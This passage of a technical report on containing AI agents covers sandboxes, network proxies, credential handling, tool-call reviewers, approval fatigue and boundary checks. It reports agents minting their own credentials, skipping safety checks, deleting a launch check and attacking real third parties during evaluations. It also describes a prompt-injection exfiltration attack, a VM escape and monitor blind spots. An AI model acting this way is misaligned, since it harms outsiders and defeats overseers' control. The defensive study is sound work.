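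The process sandbox does not protect against anything that happens before it starts, or on a machine where it never starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. It fixed them by having Claude Code wait for that agreement before acting on the project's settings. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which covers the version for US government agencies, coding sessions on Windows still have no process sandbox. On Linux, commands can run without it if a required package is missing or the sandbox can't start. Sandlock, by contrast, does not run if the kernel can't support its rules.

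Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to be able to evaluate shell commands. The first version therefore ran inside a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The host shared only the folder the user had selected and a folder of Claude's settings, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive an agent gaining root inside the virtual machine, because they operate outside its kernel. Anthropic relied on those two and deliberately kept the other four, which depend on that kernel, simple.

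A control can survive and still permit too much access. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that an agent with full privileges inside Cowork's local guest could read and write files across the host Mac, outside the shared folder. They estimated that this had exposed about 500,000 macOS users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix, though the next version ran in the cloud by default. In May, Anthropic had described the architecture as designed to limit a compromised Claude to the user's chosen folder. Anthropic may have counted the surviving mechanisms correctly, but that count was not enough to support its broader claim about the folder limit.

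### Where to run the agent loop

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop, which calls the model and passes on the actions it proposes, ran inside the virtual machine with the agent's code. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, and an injected prompt or a tired user can lead that process to exempt a command. Cowork's design had a security advantage here because no outside process could grant such exemptions.

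But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved out the local tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools, partly because some had to communicate with other software on the host.

Anthropic reports that moving the loop had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still confined the agent's code. That reason holds for code, but in local sessions Claude's built-in tools for reading files, writing files and fetching web pages also run on the host, where the application's permission checks limit them. Those checks are channel gates, and a mistake in one would expose the user's files even if the virtual machine worked correctly.

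Microsoft moved the loop out of the agent's machine to improve security. The first design of its Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs cloud services, kept the harness, the agent's code and the credentials on one machine. In an early test, the agent's access to a code repository expired. The agent could read the harness's files, and it arranged a new credential for itself instead of leaving that to the harness. Microsoft argues that more checks on the same machine would not have solved the problem, because the agent could inspect or disable them.

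The new design keeps reasoning and orchestration in a trusted runtime and gives each agent a microVM for its code and tools. The runtime and the microVM communicate through a narrow interface. The agent can install packages and start any process inside the microVM, but the systems that set policy and issue credentials don't share its file system. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers so that each agent would have its own kernel. Even with this split, Microsoft later found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still available through another route.

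These experiences are largely compatible. The loop needs protection if it holds credentials or decides what the agent may do, as it did in Microsoft's first design. Otherwise, it can run beside the agent's code, provided that something outside enforces the limits. Cowork now works this way in the cloud, where each session's loop and code share one temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic keeps the network proxy and the tokens for connected services outside the sandbox.

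The cloud version also responds to user complaints. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an explanation from Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic. Users disliked how much disk space and battery power a local virtual machine used and its effect on performance, and their work stopped when they closed their laptops. The tradeoff is that Anthropic's servers now process any local files that a cloud session opens.

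Placing the agent loop outside the virtual machine complicates an incident stop. In a local Cowork session, Claude can't run code when the virtual machine is unavailable, but it can still use its file and web tools, so shutting down only the virtual machine doesn't stop the agent.

*Airlock* extends the separation to the supervisor, the component that enforces policy and keeps logs, protecting it from both the agent and the host. If the supervisor runs as ordinary host software, an agent that escapes to the host can attack it. If the supervisor shares the agent's virtual machine, an agent that takes over that machine's kernel also controls the supervisor. *Airlock* puts the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, which the hardware isolates from each other and from the host. The supervisor's machine handles all of the agent's file and network operations.

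This arrangement still depends on the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's software. In tests on a development board that approximated the intended hardware, file performance and the delay on small network messages worsened by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by at least half. The host can still delay or suspend either machine. *Airlock* does not guarantee protection against this, but the host's ability to do so would be useful to an operator who needs to halt the agent.

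### What host security software cannot see

Many companies run endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the processes and files on each computer for signs of an attack. When Cowork runs locally, this software detects the virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it. When Cowork runs in the cloud, the activity doesn't take place on the company's computer. Isolating an agent can therefore make it safer but also deprive the security team of its usual means of noticing that the agent has misbehaved.

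Exported logs replace some of what the team loses. Administrators can collect records of Cowork's activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. Anthropic acknowledges that these exports, which administrators retrieve after the event, do not replace live monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, an earlier version of the current guide, Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, a service from which companies can retrieve usage records. The Compliance API now includes this activity.

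Coverage still varies between products. In the government version, the Compliance API records sign-ins and configuration changes but never tool calls or conversations. An agency can send tool-call records to its own collection system. These records show the tool, the outcome, the duration and whether the user approved, but they include the content of prompts and responses only if an administrator turns that on. Chat and Cowork sessions also write a much fuller log to the user's disk, but the application doesn't send it anywhere.

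A log of tool calls is less detailed than the records endpoint software normally keeps. One shell command can start a script that launches a hundred processes, but the log may show only one call. A monitor inside the guest could record each process, but an agent with root access there could switch it off or falsify its records.

*Airlock* logs at the boundary instead. The supervisor records every file and network operation it handles, and the agent can't alter the log. The log leaves out computation inside the agent's machine, so it may show that a file left but not how the agent chose it. An operator could run monitors both inside the guest and at the boundary and compare their records. If the inner monitor stopped recording while the outer one still recorded traffic, the operator would have good reason to suspect that the agent had taken over the guest.

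## Limiting network reach, credentials and tools

An agent in a completely sealed virtual machine would be useless for most jobs, because it has to reach its model and often needs packages, data or outside services. The agent can misuse each opening the operator makes without having to break out of the virtual machine. To reduce this risk, the operator can limit which machines the agent may contact, what it may ask them to do and whose authority its requests carry.

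### The path of an outbound request

OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents, denies all outbound traffic unless a policy allows it. According to *Airlock*, which builds on OpenShell, users create agents and supply the agents' policies and credentials through a control plane called the gateway. The gateway starts a separate supervisor for each agent. The agent runs in a sandbox under a broker, a small unprivileged program that intercepts the agent's attempts to open connections.

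Suppose the agent wants to read a bug report on a code-hosting site that requires a login. The request goes through four steps:

1. The agent's program tries to open a connection. The broker catches the attempt and forwards it to the supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the network policy, and refuses anything the policy does not allow.
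3. The supervisor replaces the request's placeholder token with the real one, but only if the policy approves the destination.
4. The supervisor opens the connection to the site, sends the request and relays the reply to the agent.

An outer fence blocks every network path from the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor. Without it, hostile code could skip the broker and connect directly. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that the fence's form depends on where the sandbox runs. With Docker, the agent's container has no network, only a private channel to the supervisor. On Kubernetes, the fence is a set of network rules, and the operator has to supply networking software that enforces them. The same policy could therefore give much weaker protection on a badly configured cluster.

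The policy also names the programs that may use each destination. OpenShell records a fingerprint of a permitted program's file when it first encounters the program, and refuses the connection if the file later changes. This prevents an agent from overwriting the version-control program with its own code to inherit that program's access. The protection is weak if the policy names a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, because any Python script the agent writes can then use the destination.

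A permitted hostname can also lead to an unexpected machine. After approving a hostname, OpenShell's proxy looks up its address and rejects internal addresses that the policy has not declared. It always blocks the address range that cloud machines use to fetch their credentials. CrowdStrike's proxy looks up each hostname once and connects only to the address it found, so nobody can redirect the connection by changing the hostname's address after the check.

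Some of OpenShell's defaults are looser than "deny by default" suggests. If a policy lists a destination without any request rules, the agent can send it any web request, including one that deletes data. If the operator adds request rules, the proxy by default logs violations but still forwards the traffic. NVIDIA recommends using this mode to test the rules against real traffic before switching to enforcement, which the operator has to do.

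### What Airlock adds and what it costs

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a version of OpenShell in which the supervisor ran inside each sandbox and started the agent as a restricted process. OpenShell's later design separates the supervisor from the agent, for example by running them in different containers. *Airlock* puts them in separate virtual machines.

The agent's virtual machine has no usable network device. If the agent takes over the machine's kernel and replaces the broker, it can only send requests to the supervisor, which still checks them. The supervisor opens the channel itself and accepts no connections from the agent's machine. Even if the agent found another way onto the network, it would not have the real credentials.

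*Airlock* also copies the supervisor's log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger confirms the record. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor, the ledger still holds the earlier history, although the last few seconds of file accesses and name lookups may be missing.

*Airlock* measured a halving of network bandwidth, but whole tasks slowed much less. The evaluation ran 12 tasks six times each, with and without the added separation. The separation raised the mean time per task by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Work on the local machine took a third longer, but the agent spent over 70% of the total time waiting for its model. The ledger added about a quarter of a second to each new encrypted connection and brought the mean to 95.0 seconds, so the full design made tasks about 11% slower.

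These times come from a development board because no commercial processor with the necessary features was available. They measure only speed. The security analysis excludes misuse of remote services that the policy allows, so an agent may still harm others through a service it is allowed to contact.

### Transitive reach

A destination check normally covers only the next machine on the route. Transitive reach is everything the agent could contact by taking over one service after another.

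Consider a hypothetical laboratory that hosts its own model and tests an agent in a sandbox with no route to the internet. The agent may contact a model proxy and a package mirror. An arrow from one system to another means that the first can open a connection to the second:

- sandbox → model proxy → model servers
- sandbox → package mirror → internet
- package mirror → control plane → internet

The graph has no direct arrow from the sandbox to the internet, so a connection test from inside the sandbox would fail. But two indirect paths lead there, one through the mirror alone and one through the mirror and the control plane. To follow either path, the agent would have to take over each system along the way or trick it into forwarding a request. The graph doesn't show how difficult that would be.

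The laboratory has to remove the mirror's links to both the internet and the control plane, because removing only the internet link would leave the path through the control plane open. With both links removed, an agent that took over the mirror would gain no new connections. Removing only the link from the sandbox to the mirror would also close both paths, but the laboratory would have to install every package before the test began.

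A separate importer can download new packages, check them and copy them to the mirror. This adds an arrow from the importer to the internet and another from the importer to the mirror, but neither gives the sandbox a path out. However, the mirror replies to the importer over their connection, so an agent in control of the mirror could use those replies to attack the importer. The importer should therefore accept as little as possible from the mirror. Guan and colleagues avoided this problem in their worm experiment by storing all the packages in advance.

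A connection graph doesn't show every way that information can travel. Two sandboxes that share a mirror have no arrow between them, but their agents can leave each other messages on it unless their access is read-only.

The graph can also change during a run. An agent that gains authority over the control plane may be able to restore a route the operator has just removed. Operators therefore need to search for paths to the internet and to any system that can change the network.

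### OpenAI's network changes after July 2026

After the July incident, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM sandbox. At first it also blocked all outbound traffic from those workloads, and later removed the package service from the environment. These were emergency measures, and OpenAI has since set out a longer-term design.

The new design forbids high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through other services. If a high-risk workflow needs web material, it may use only a service that holds cached copies. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads may fetch live pages through that service. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that high-risk workloads can still reach.

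OpenAI now places separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster, the group of machines that hosts it. If an agent escapes its sandbox onto the underlying machine, the cluster's controls should still limit where it can connect. The two layers are independent only if no single credential can change both and neither depends on a service that the agent can take over.

Further controls prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new outbound paths. During the incident, agents with administrator rights over a cluster created load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to internal machines. This potentially exposed some of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI responded by blocking the creation of internet-facing load balancers.

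OpenAI also monitors approved connections for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic. This helps because an approved connection can still carry something it shouldn't. OpenAI aims to leave few or no paths out even if an entire cluster is compromised, and says some of the work is still in progress.

### An allowlist grants functions as well as destinations

Anthropic treats an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, though operators often think of it as a list of places an agent may visit. It began doing so after an outside researcher reported a flaw in Claude Cowork. Cowork needed Anthropic's API to work, so its network proxy allowed traffic there, but the API also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account.

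In the reported attack, a malicious file contained hidden instructions that led Claude to upload a user's other files to an account controlled by the attacker. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list, so the data reached the attacker without any malfunction in the virtual machine or the destination filter.

Anthropic added a second proxy that accepts requests to its interface only if they use the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine. It rejects any other key, including one supplied by an attacker. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material on the agent's behalf. Claude can still reach the interface, but only under the user's own session.

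Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. This placement fits poorly with the nesting rule, because an agent that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to alter the check. The check does stop the reported attack, in which Claude followed bad instructions without taking over the machine. The flaw was in a proxy Anthropic had written itself, while the hypervisor and the other widely used isolation software had been reliable.

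Destination rules prevent some accidents. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent once needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet and sent the image there. The image came from a test, but the same behavior could have exposed customer data. A default-deny rule blocks this kind of upload, because nobody would have put the service on the list of allowed destinations.

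The rules help much less when a permitted destination is a good place to hide or publish data. For example, a coding agent may need access to a code-hosting site that also hosts strangers' public projects. Request rules can limit that access to reading, or to one project. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted before the upload runs.

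Even a narrow rule leaves some risk if it gives the agent any write access. An agent allowed to comment on one approved project could post confidential text there. Checking the destination would not catch this, because the project is approved. The operator can also inspect the content, limit how much the agent posts or require approval for each comment.

### Credentials that an agent can use but not keep

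Narrowing a credential's permissions can limit the damage if it is stolen. Anthropic considers this insufficient on its own, because it assumes limits on what Claude can do with a restricted token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Its hosted agent service therefore keeps the tokens for custom tools in a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy identifies the session, fetches the right token from the vault and calls the tool.

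The table compares a shared credential stored in each sandbox with separate credentials that a proxy issues and adds to requests. The difference is greatest when many runs are active at once.

| | Shared, long-lived credential in the sandbox | Per-run, short-lived credential added by a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can copy | The working secret | A placeholder that is useless outside the proxy |
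| How long a stolen secret works | Until someone replaces it | Until it expires, often within the run |
| What the service's records show | That one of many runs made the request | Which run made the request |
| Effect of cancelling it | Every run loses access | One run loses access |
| Main remaining weakness | Any run can expose all the others | The agent can misuse it through the proxy |

OpenAI's research workloads used a shared credential for the package service until early July 2026, when OpenAI removed it from new workloads. Separate credentials would have helped investigators tell the runs apart. They also make it easier to cut off one agent during an incident without interrupting everyone else's work.

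Microsoft limits credentials especially tightly. When a program in the agent's microVM requests a credential, it receives a placeholder that works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A placeholder issued for uploading code to one branch of a project cannot authorise a change to another project or a second upload. The proxy adds a real, short-lived credential only after checking these limits. The programs still request credentials in the usual way, so Microsoft did not have to rewrite them.

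Anthropic uses a similar check for code uploads from the web version of Claude Code. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the version-control program in the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy confirms that the upload goes to the permitted branch and then attaches the real token. This protects the user's other branches, even if the token would allow changes to them.

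Adding credentials at a proxy prevents theft but leaves misuse possible. An agent with permission to delete a record can do so through the proxy without seeing the token. The proxy also becomes an attractive target because it can use many secrets. CrowdStrike uses only test and decoy credentials in its test environments to reduce what an intruder could gain. It can cancel the test credentials immediately, and the decoys warn of theft.

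A real credential can also return to the sandbox by accident. *Airlock* points out that a service might repeat the request's login details in its reply. An operator can reduce this danger with credentials tied to a particular connection, or with a cryptographic key that signs requests but isn't sent with them.

Other secrets reach an agent in the data it reads. During an investigation, Microsoft's agent once found a customer's credential in a code repository and quoted it in its findings. It also saved the credential to memory with a note never to use it, but the note did not remove the credential from any of those places. Microsoft is now testing a filter that removes sensitive values from tool results before the model reads them, though it can remove only the values it recognises.

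If an agent that serves several people always acts with one powerful identity, a junior employee could ask it to do something the employee has no right to do. Microsoft therefore sets the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to who is asking. The agent can narrow that person's authority but cannot add to it, even if it also serves an administrator.

### Checking tool calls

Some tools act on systems outside the sandbox. A request to shut down a server may use an approved connection and a valid credential and still be a serious mistake, so the operator also needs a check that evaluates the proposed action and its arguments.

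Microsoft's agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check. Instead of stopping, the agent recalled an earlier case in which the shutdown had been safe and shut the machine down. Network and credential controls could not have identified the mistake, because the agent was using its legitimate access.

Microsoft's current rule lets the agent read freely, requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. Microsoft is building a separate guard that would let some changes proceed without a human. Its decisions would depend on the operation, its target and the evidence for it, so restarting an unresponsive test server might proceed while restarting a critical server would wait for a person. The guard would also refer an action to a person if evidence was missing, which would have caught the unfinished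 checks. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

Tools need to be checked continually because their behavior can change after an operator approves them. Anthropic notes that a user can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version, while the provider of a remote tool can change it at any time. Microsoft found that a tool server could quietly expand what it offered after approval, and has since fixed this. A fingerprint of a tool's published description would reveal changes to the description, but not changes in behavior that leave the description the same.

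The operator also has to check what a tool returns, because the results can contain prompt injections. Anthropic favours inspecting results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay, because a later log may show only a successful, authorised request.

Claude Code's auto mode checks most commands and outside tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer, itself an AI model, sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier tool calls. This makes it harder for the agent to persuade the reviewer to approve an action, or for text planted in a file to influence the reviewer. It also means the reviewer sometimes lacks useful context, such as whether the agent looked up a job's name or guessed it.

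A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also released some dangerous actions, raising the share that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real overeager actions. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

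In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets or code to outsiders, whatever the user seems to have said.

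Auto mode also limits repeated attempts. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, it passes control to a human, or ends the process if no human is present. This prevents an agent from proposing endless variations until one is approved, but it doesn't help if the agent's first harmful action is approved.

### Human approval and fatigue

In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's permission prompts fell 84% after sandboxing, so a developer who would have seen 50 prompts would see eight. Seeing fewer prompts does not guarantee that developers will pay closer attention to each one.

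Anthropic later reported that users approved 97% of prompts, compared with the earlier 93%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may pay more attention to a plan because it is a larger and less frequent decision. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution.

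To test attention more directly, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a coding environment set up for the study and did not know which behavior it measured. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

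Adding a human check after auto mode would have helped very little in this study. Auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had blocked only six of those. Together, they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. However, a person who saw only the few commands that auto mode could not clearly classify might be more alert than the testers were.

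The testers were not protecting their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference is in the same direction as the experiment's result, but users who choose manual approval may do different work from those who choose auto mode, so the review alone cannot show that the mode caused it.

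Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though it has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs. The study shows that people are poor at catching danger in a long series of routine prompts, but it does not show how well an expert with time to investigate would judge one unusual request.

Approvals can also last longer than the operator needs. If an agent in NVIDIA's OpenShell requests a destination outside its policy, OpenShell blocks the request and asks the operator to approve it. Approval adds the destination to that sandbox's policy, where it stays through restarts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. An operator who wants to permit one download may therefore give the agent lasting access to that destination. CrowdStrike's system instead lets operators approve an action once or for the rest of the run.

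## Checking boundaries before and during a run

An operator can specify every boundary correctly and still run an agent with one missing, because the machines may not match the specification. The missing boundary can go unnoticed for months if nobody tests the boundary itself.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own hacking evaluations for runs that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs and describes three incidents. In each one, the model had to find a secret hidden on a machine in a simulated network and was told that it had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which had built the environment, knew that the environment did have access.

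Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs, it extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public Python registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped after identifying it as real. The affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

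In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so Anthropic had not known which of its runs were connected. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had mainly blamed the setup, because a model told it has no internet access may treat real systems as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

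The instructions recorded what Anthropic intended but were not evidence of what the network allowed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. According to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, Irregular also ran the environments behind incidents that Meta and OpenAI disclosed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents disclosed later to the same underlying issue as Anthropic's, which makes one supplier's mistake a common-cause failure across several laboratories.

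Trial runs would have been a poor way to find the mistake. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, an operator would need to watch about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. An attempt to connect to the internet could have revealed the open route immediately, because the route was there whether or not a model used it.

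### A two-sided check before launch

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A thorough check tests each boundary from both sides. A probe inside attempts forbidden connections, and an observer outside confirms that the boundary blocked them. The sequence below extends Anthropic's rule and the launch permits that Guan and colleagues used in their worm experiment. Neither source contains the whole sequence.

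1. The organisation that ordered the test lists connections the agent must not be able to make, such as those to a public website, the control plane or another run's sandbox.
2. A machine outside the boundary contacts the observer to show that the observer can detect a connection.
3. Probes inside the boundary attempt every forbidden connection. They also attempt a permitted one to show that the probes themselves work.
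4. The observer reports which attempts the boundary refused and which ones got through.
5. The launch system compares the two reports and starts the run only if they agree that the boundary blocked every forbidden attempt. A missing, late or contradictory report stops the launch.

The first step matters because Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. If Irregular had written the list alone, it might have marked internet access as correct. The probes also need to run on every machine the agent might use, including the simulated targets it is supposed to break into. Some machines that Claude reached during the exercises had internet access, so a probe on its starting machine alone might have found nothing wrong.

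The table shows why one report is not enough. Only the first result permits a launch.

| Inside probe reports | Outside observer reports | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Every forbidden attempt failed | The boundary refused every attempt | The boundary works on the tested routes |
| Every forbidden attempt failed | No attempts seen | The probe didn't run, or something else stopped the traffic |
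| Every forbidden attempt failed | An attempt got through | Data can leave, although no reply comes back |
| An attempt succeeded | No attempt got through | Something inside answered in place of the real destination |
| An attempt succeeded | The same attempt got through | The boundary is open |
| Nothing | Anything | Nobody knows whether the boundary works |

Guan and colleagues found a minor flaw of the third kind when they reviewed their containment after the experiment. A program with full privileges in a virtual machine could have sent messages to a few services on the host. It would have received no replies, so from inside the virtual machine the attempt would have looked like a failure.

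Their caching proxy could produce the fourth result, because it answers requests for stored web content as if the internet were available. Anthropic's research model made the opposite mistake when, after a long time testing the real internet, it concluded that what it had reached was a complete replica.

In the worm experiment, a health checker on the host continuously verified the containment rules. If any check failed, the launch service stopped issuing permits until the configuration was restored. A program that could not get a permit shut down immediately. Such checks need not slow testing much. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a one-minute check would have added less than 0.2% to the shortest run.

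### Automated red teaming

A connection test finds routes that are already open, but not those an agent could open by exploiting a flaw. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, a form of automated red teaming. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, under instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox, so a model that escapes the first reaches only the second.

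If a model fails to escape during a test, that shows only that this model failed in the time it had. Anthropic recommends a long test, because an evaluation may give the model thousands of chances to find a flaw. It also uses pre-release models to attack its own virtualization software. CrowdStrike tests its containment with a range of models and tools. In SC Media, the chief executive of Pillar Security advises testing what happens when an agent's task gets blocked, a tool fails or hostile content tries to redirect it. Teams should repeat these tests when the model, tools or permissions change, and should also show that shutdown works.

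### When internet access is deliberate

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in which every connection was intended. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

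In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent escaped its sandbox.

This environment would have passed a two-sided connection check, because AISI had approved the connection. It lacked a boundary limiting what the agents could do with that connection. As OpenAI (2026) explains, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify how they could use the internet.

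Clearer instructions might help. Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access," because the second statement may be false. But instructions are not a dependable boundary. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports on follow-up work from October. Mythos 5 kept attempting attacks after AISI told it the target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

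The task may have encouraged the agents to look outside the permitted scope. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within that scope. A pre-launch check should therefore confirm that the task has a solution. However, AISI saw the same behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

AISI also had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

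### Realism and the exposure of third parties

Evaluators have good reason to want internet access, because real attackers use it and a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. A developer might then release the model with too few safeguards and expose far more people to risk than the test would have. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for this reason.

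The case against live access is that the people a test affects have not agreed to take part. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding, and only narrowly. The problem extends beyond hacking tests. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police after Anthropic asked it to perform example tasks on random web pages.

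Evaluators can get some of the realism of internet access without exposing agents to the live internet. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, and Guan and colleagues' proxy shows that a store of saved packages can meet that need. But the store contains only what someone thought to include, so it can't show how a model would exploit something unexpected on the live internet.

Diario TI, a Spanish-language trade publication, proposes that evaluators work in stages. They would start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then allow contact with authorised destinations that hold decoy data. They would use outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations, human approval for changes and monitoring that can block an action before it does harm.

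Evaluators should have to justify live internet access, because they choose the risk and outsiders bear much of it. AISI has adopted a similar rule and no longer grants internet access by default. Engadget reports that Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations, moved others to offline versions and rebuilt others so that their tasks don't reach live websites.

### Checks during the run

A boundary that worked at launch can fail later. One cause is configuration drift, a gradual or unnoticed departure from the settings an operator approved. Drift can result from a software update, an emergency change that nobody reversed, or tampering. A boundary can also fail because the outside world changes while the settings stay the same. Irregular points out that someone may register a web address matching a fictional company's name after the evaluator has checked it, so Irregular wants to repeat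 such checks before each run.

The watchdog in the worm experiment restored altered rules and checked an important network route every 60 seconds. If a rule fails at a random moment and the watchdog repairs it at the next check, the gap lasts 30 seconds on average. On a 100-megabit-per-second connection, an agent could send about 375 megabytes in that time. Guan and colleagues had other layers to block the traffic until the watchdog acted, but an operator with only a watchdog would have nothing to block it during the gap.

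A watchdog should report every repair, because repeated changes to the same rule may mean that an agent or an intruder is altering it. A watchdog can't recognise a rule that was wrong from the start. In the worm experiment, it could only have restored the flawed rule that allowed one-way messages to the host. Repeating the two-sided check during a run can catch such mistakes, because the check tests what the rules do rather than whether they have changed.

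Attestation lets a program prove something about where or how it is running. Guan and colleagues' launch service used it to confirm that the worm was inside its enclosure. Two of the three launch checks ran in the worm's own code. One of them wrongly stopped copies on some operating systems, and the agent deleted that check several times in response. The third check ran on the host and confirmed that the request came from the virtual machines' network. Anyone with the source code could still remove the permit requirement.

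A launch permit reflects conditions at launch, which may change within an hour. An operator could make permits expire after a few minutes and renew them only while the health checks pass. The host would have to enforce the expiry, because an agent could remove an expiry check that it ran itself.

A tripwire is a decoy file, credential or address that no legitimate task should touch. Tripwires are especially useful in hacking evaluations because Irregular finds that most monitoring tools flag the attacks the model is supposed to make. In a sealed environment, a single connection to the public internet is a clear warning. By contrast, when Anthropic searched its 481 million old transcripts for signs of internet access, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review.

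Anthropic has also built a classifier that looks for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks flagged actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. In tests on the 2026 incidents, Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behavior. But a separate monitor that read the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Operators should therefore also use network records from outside the sandbox, which don't depend on the model's explanation.

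### Scoring a sandbox

aliathiullah's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, published in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. The column in TechRadar recommends this scale. A score of 0 means no enforcement. A contained program can get around a control that scores 1, an operator can change one that scores 2, and nobody can weaken one that scores 3 during the session. A score of 4 means that hardware enforces the control or that the protected resource is absent from the sandbox.

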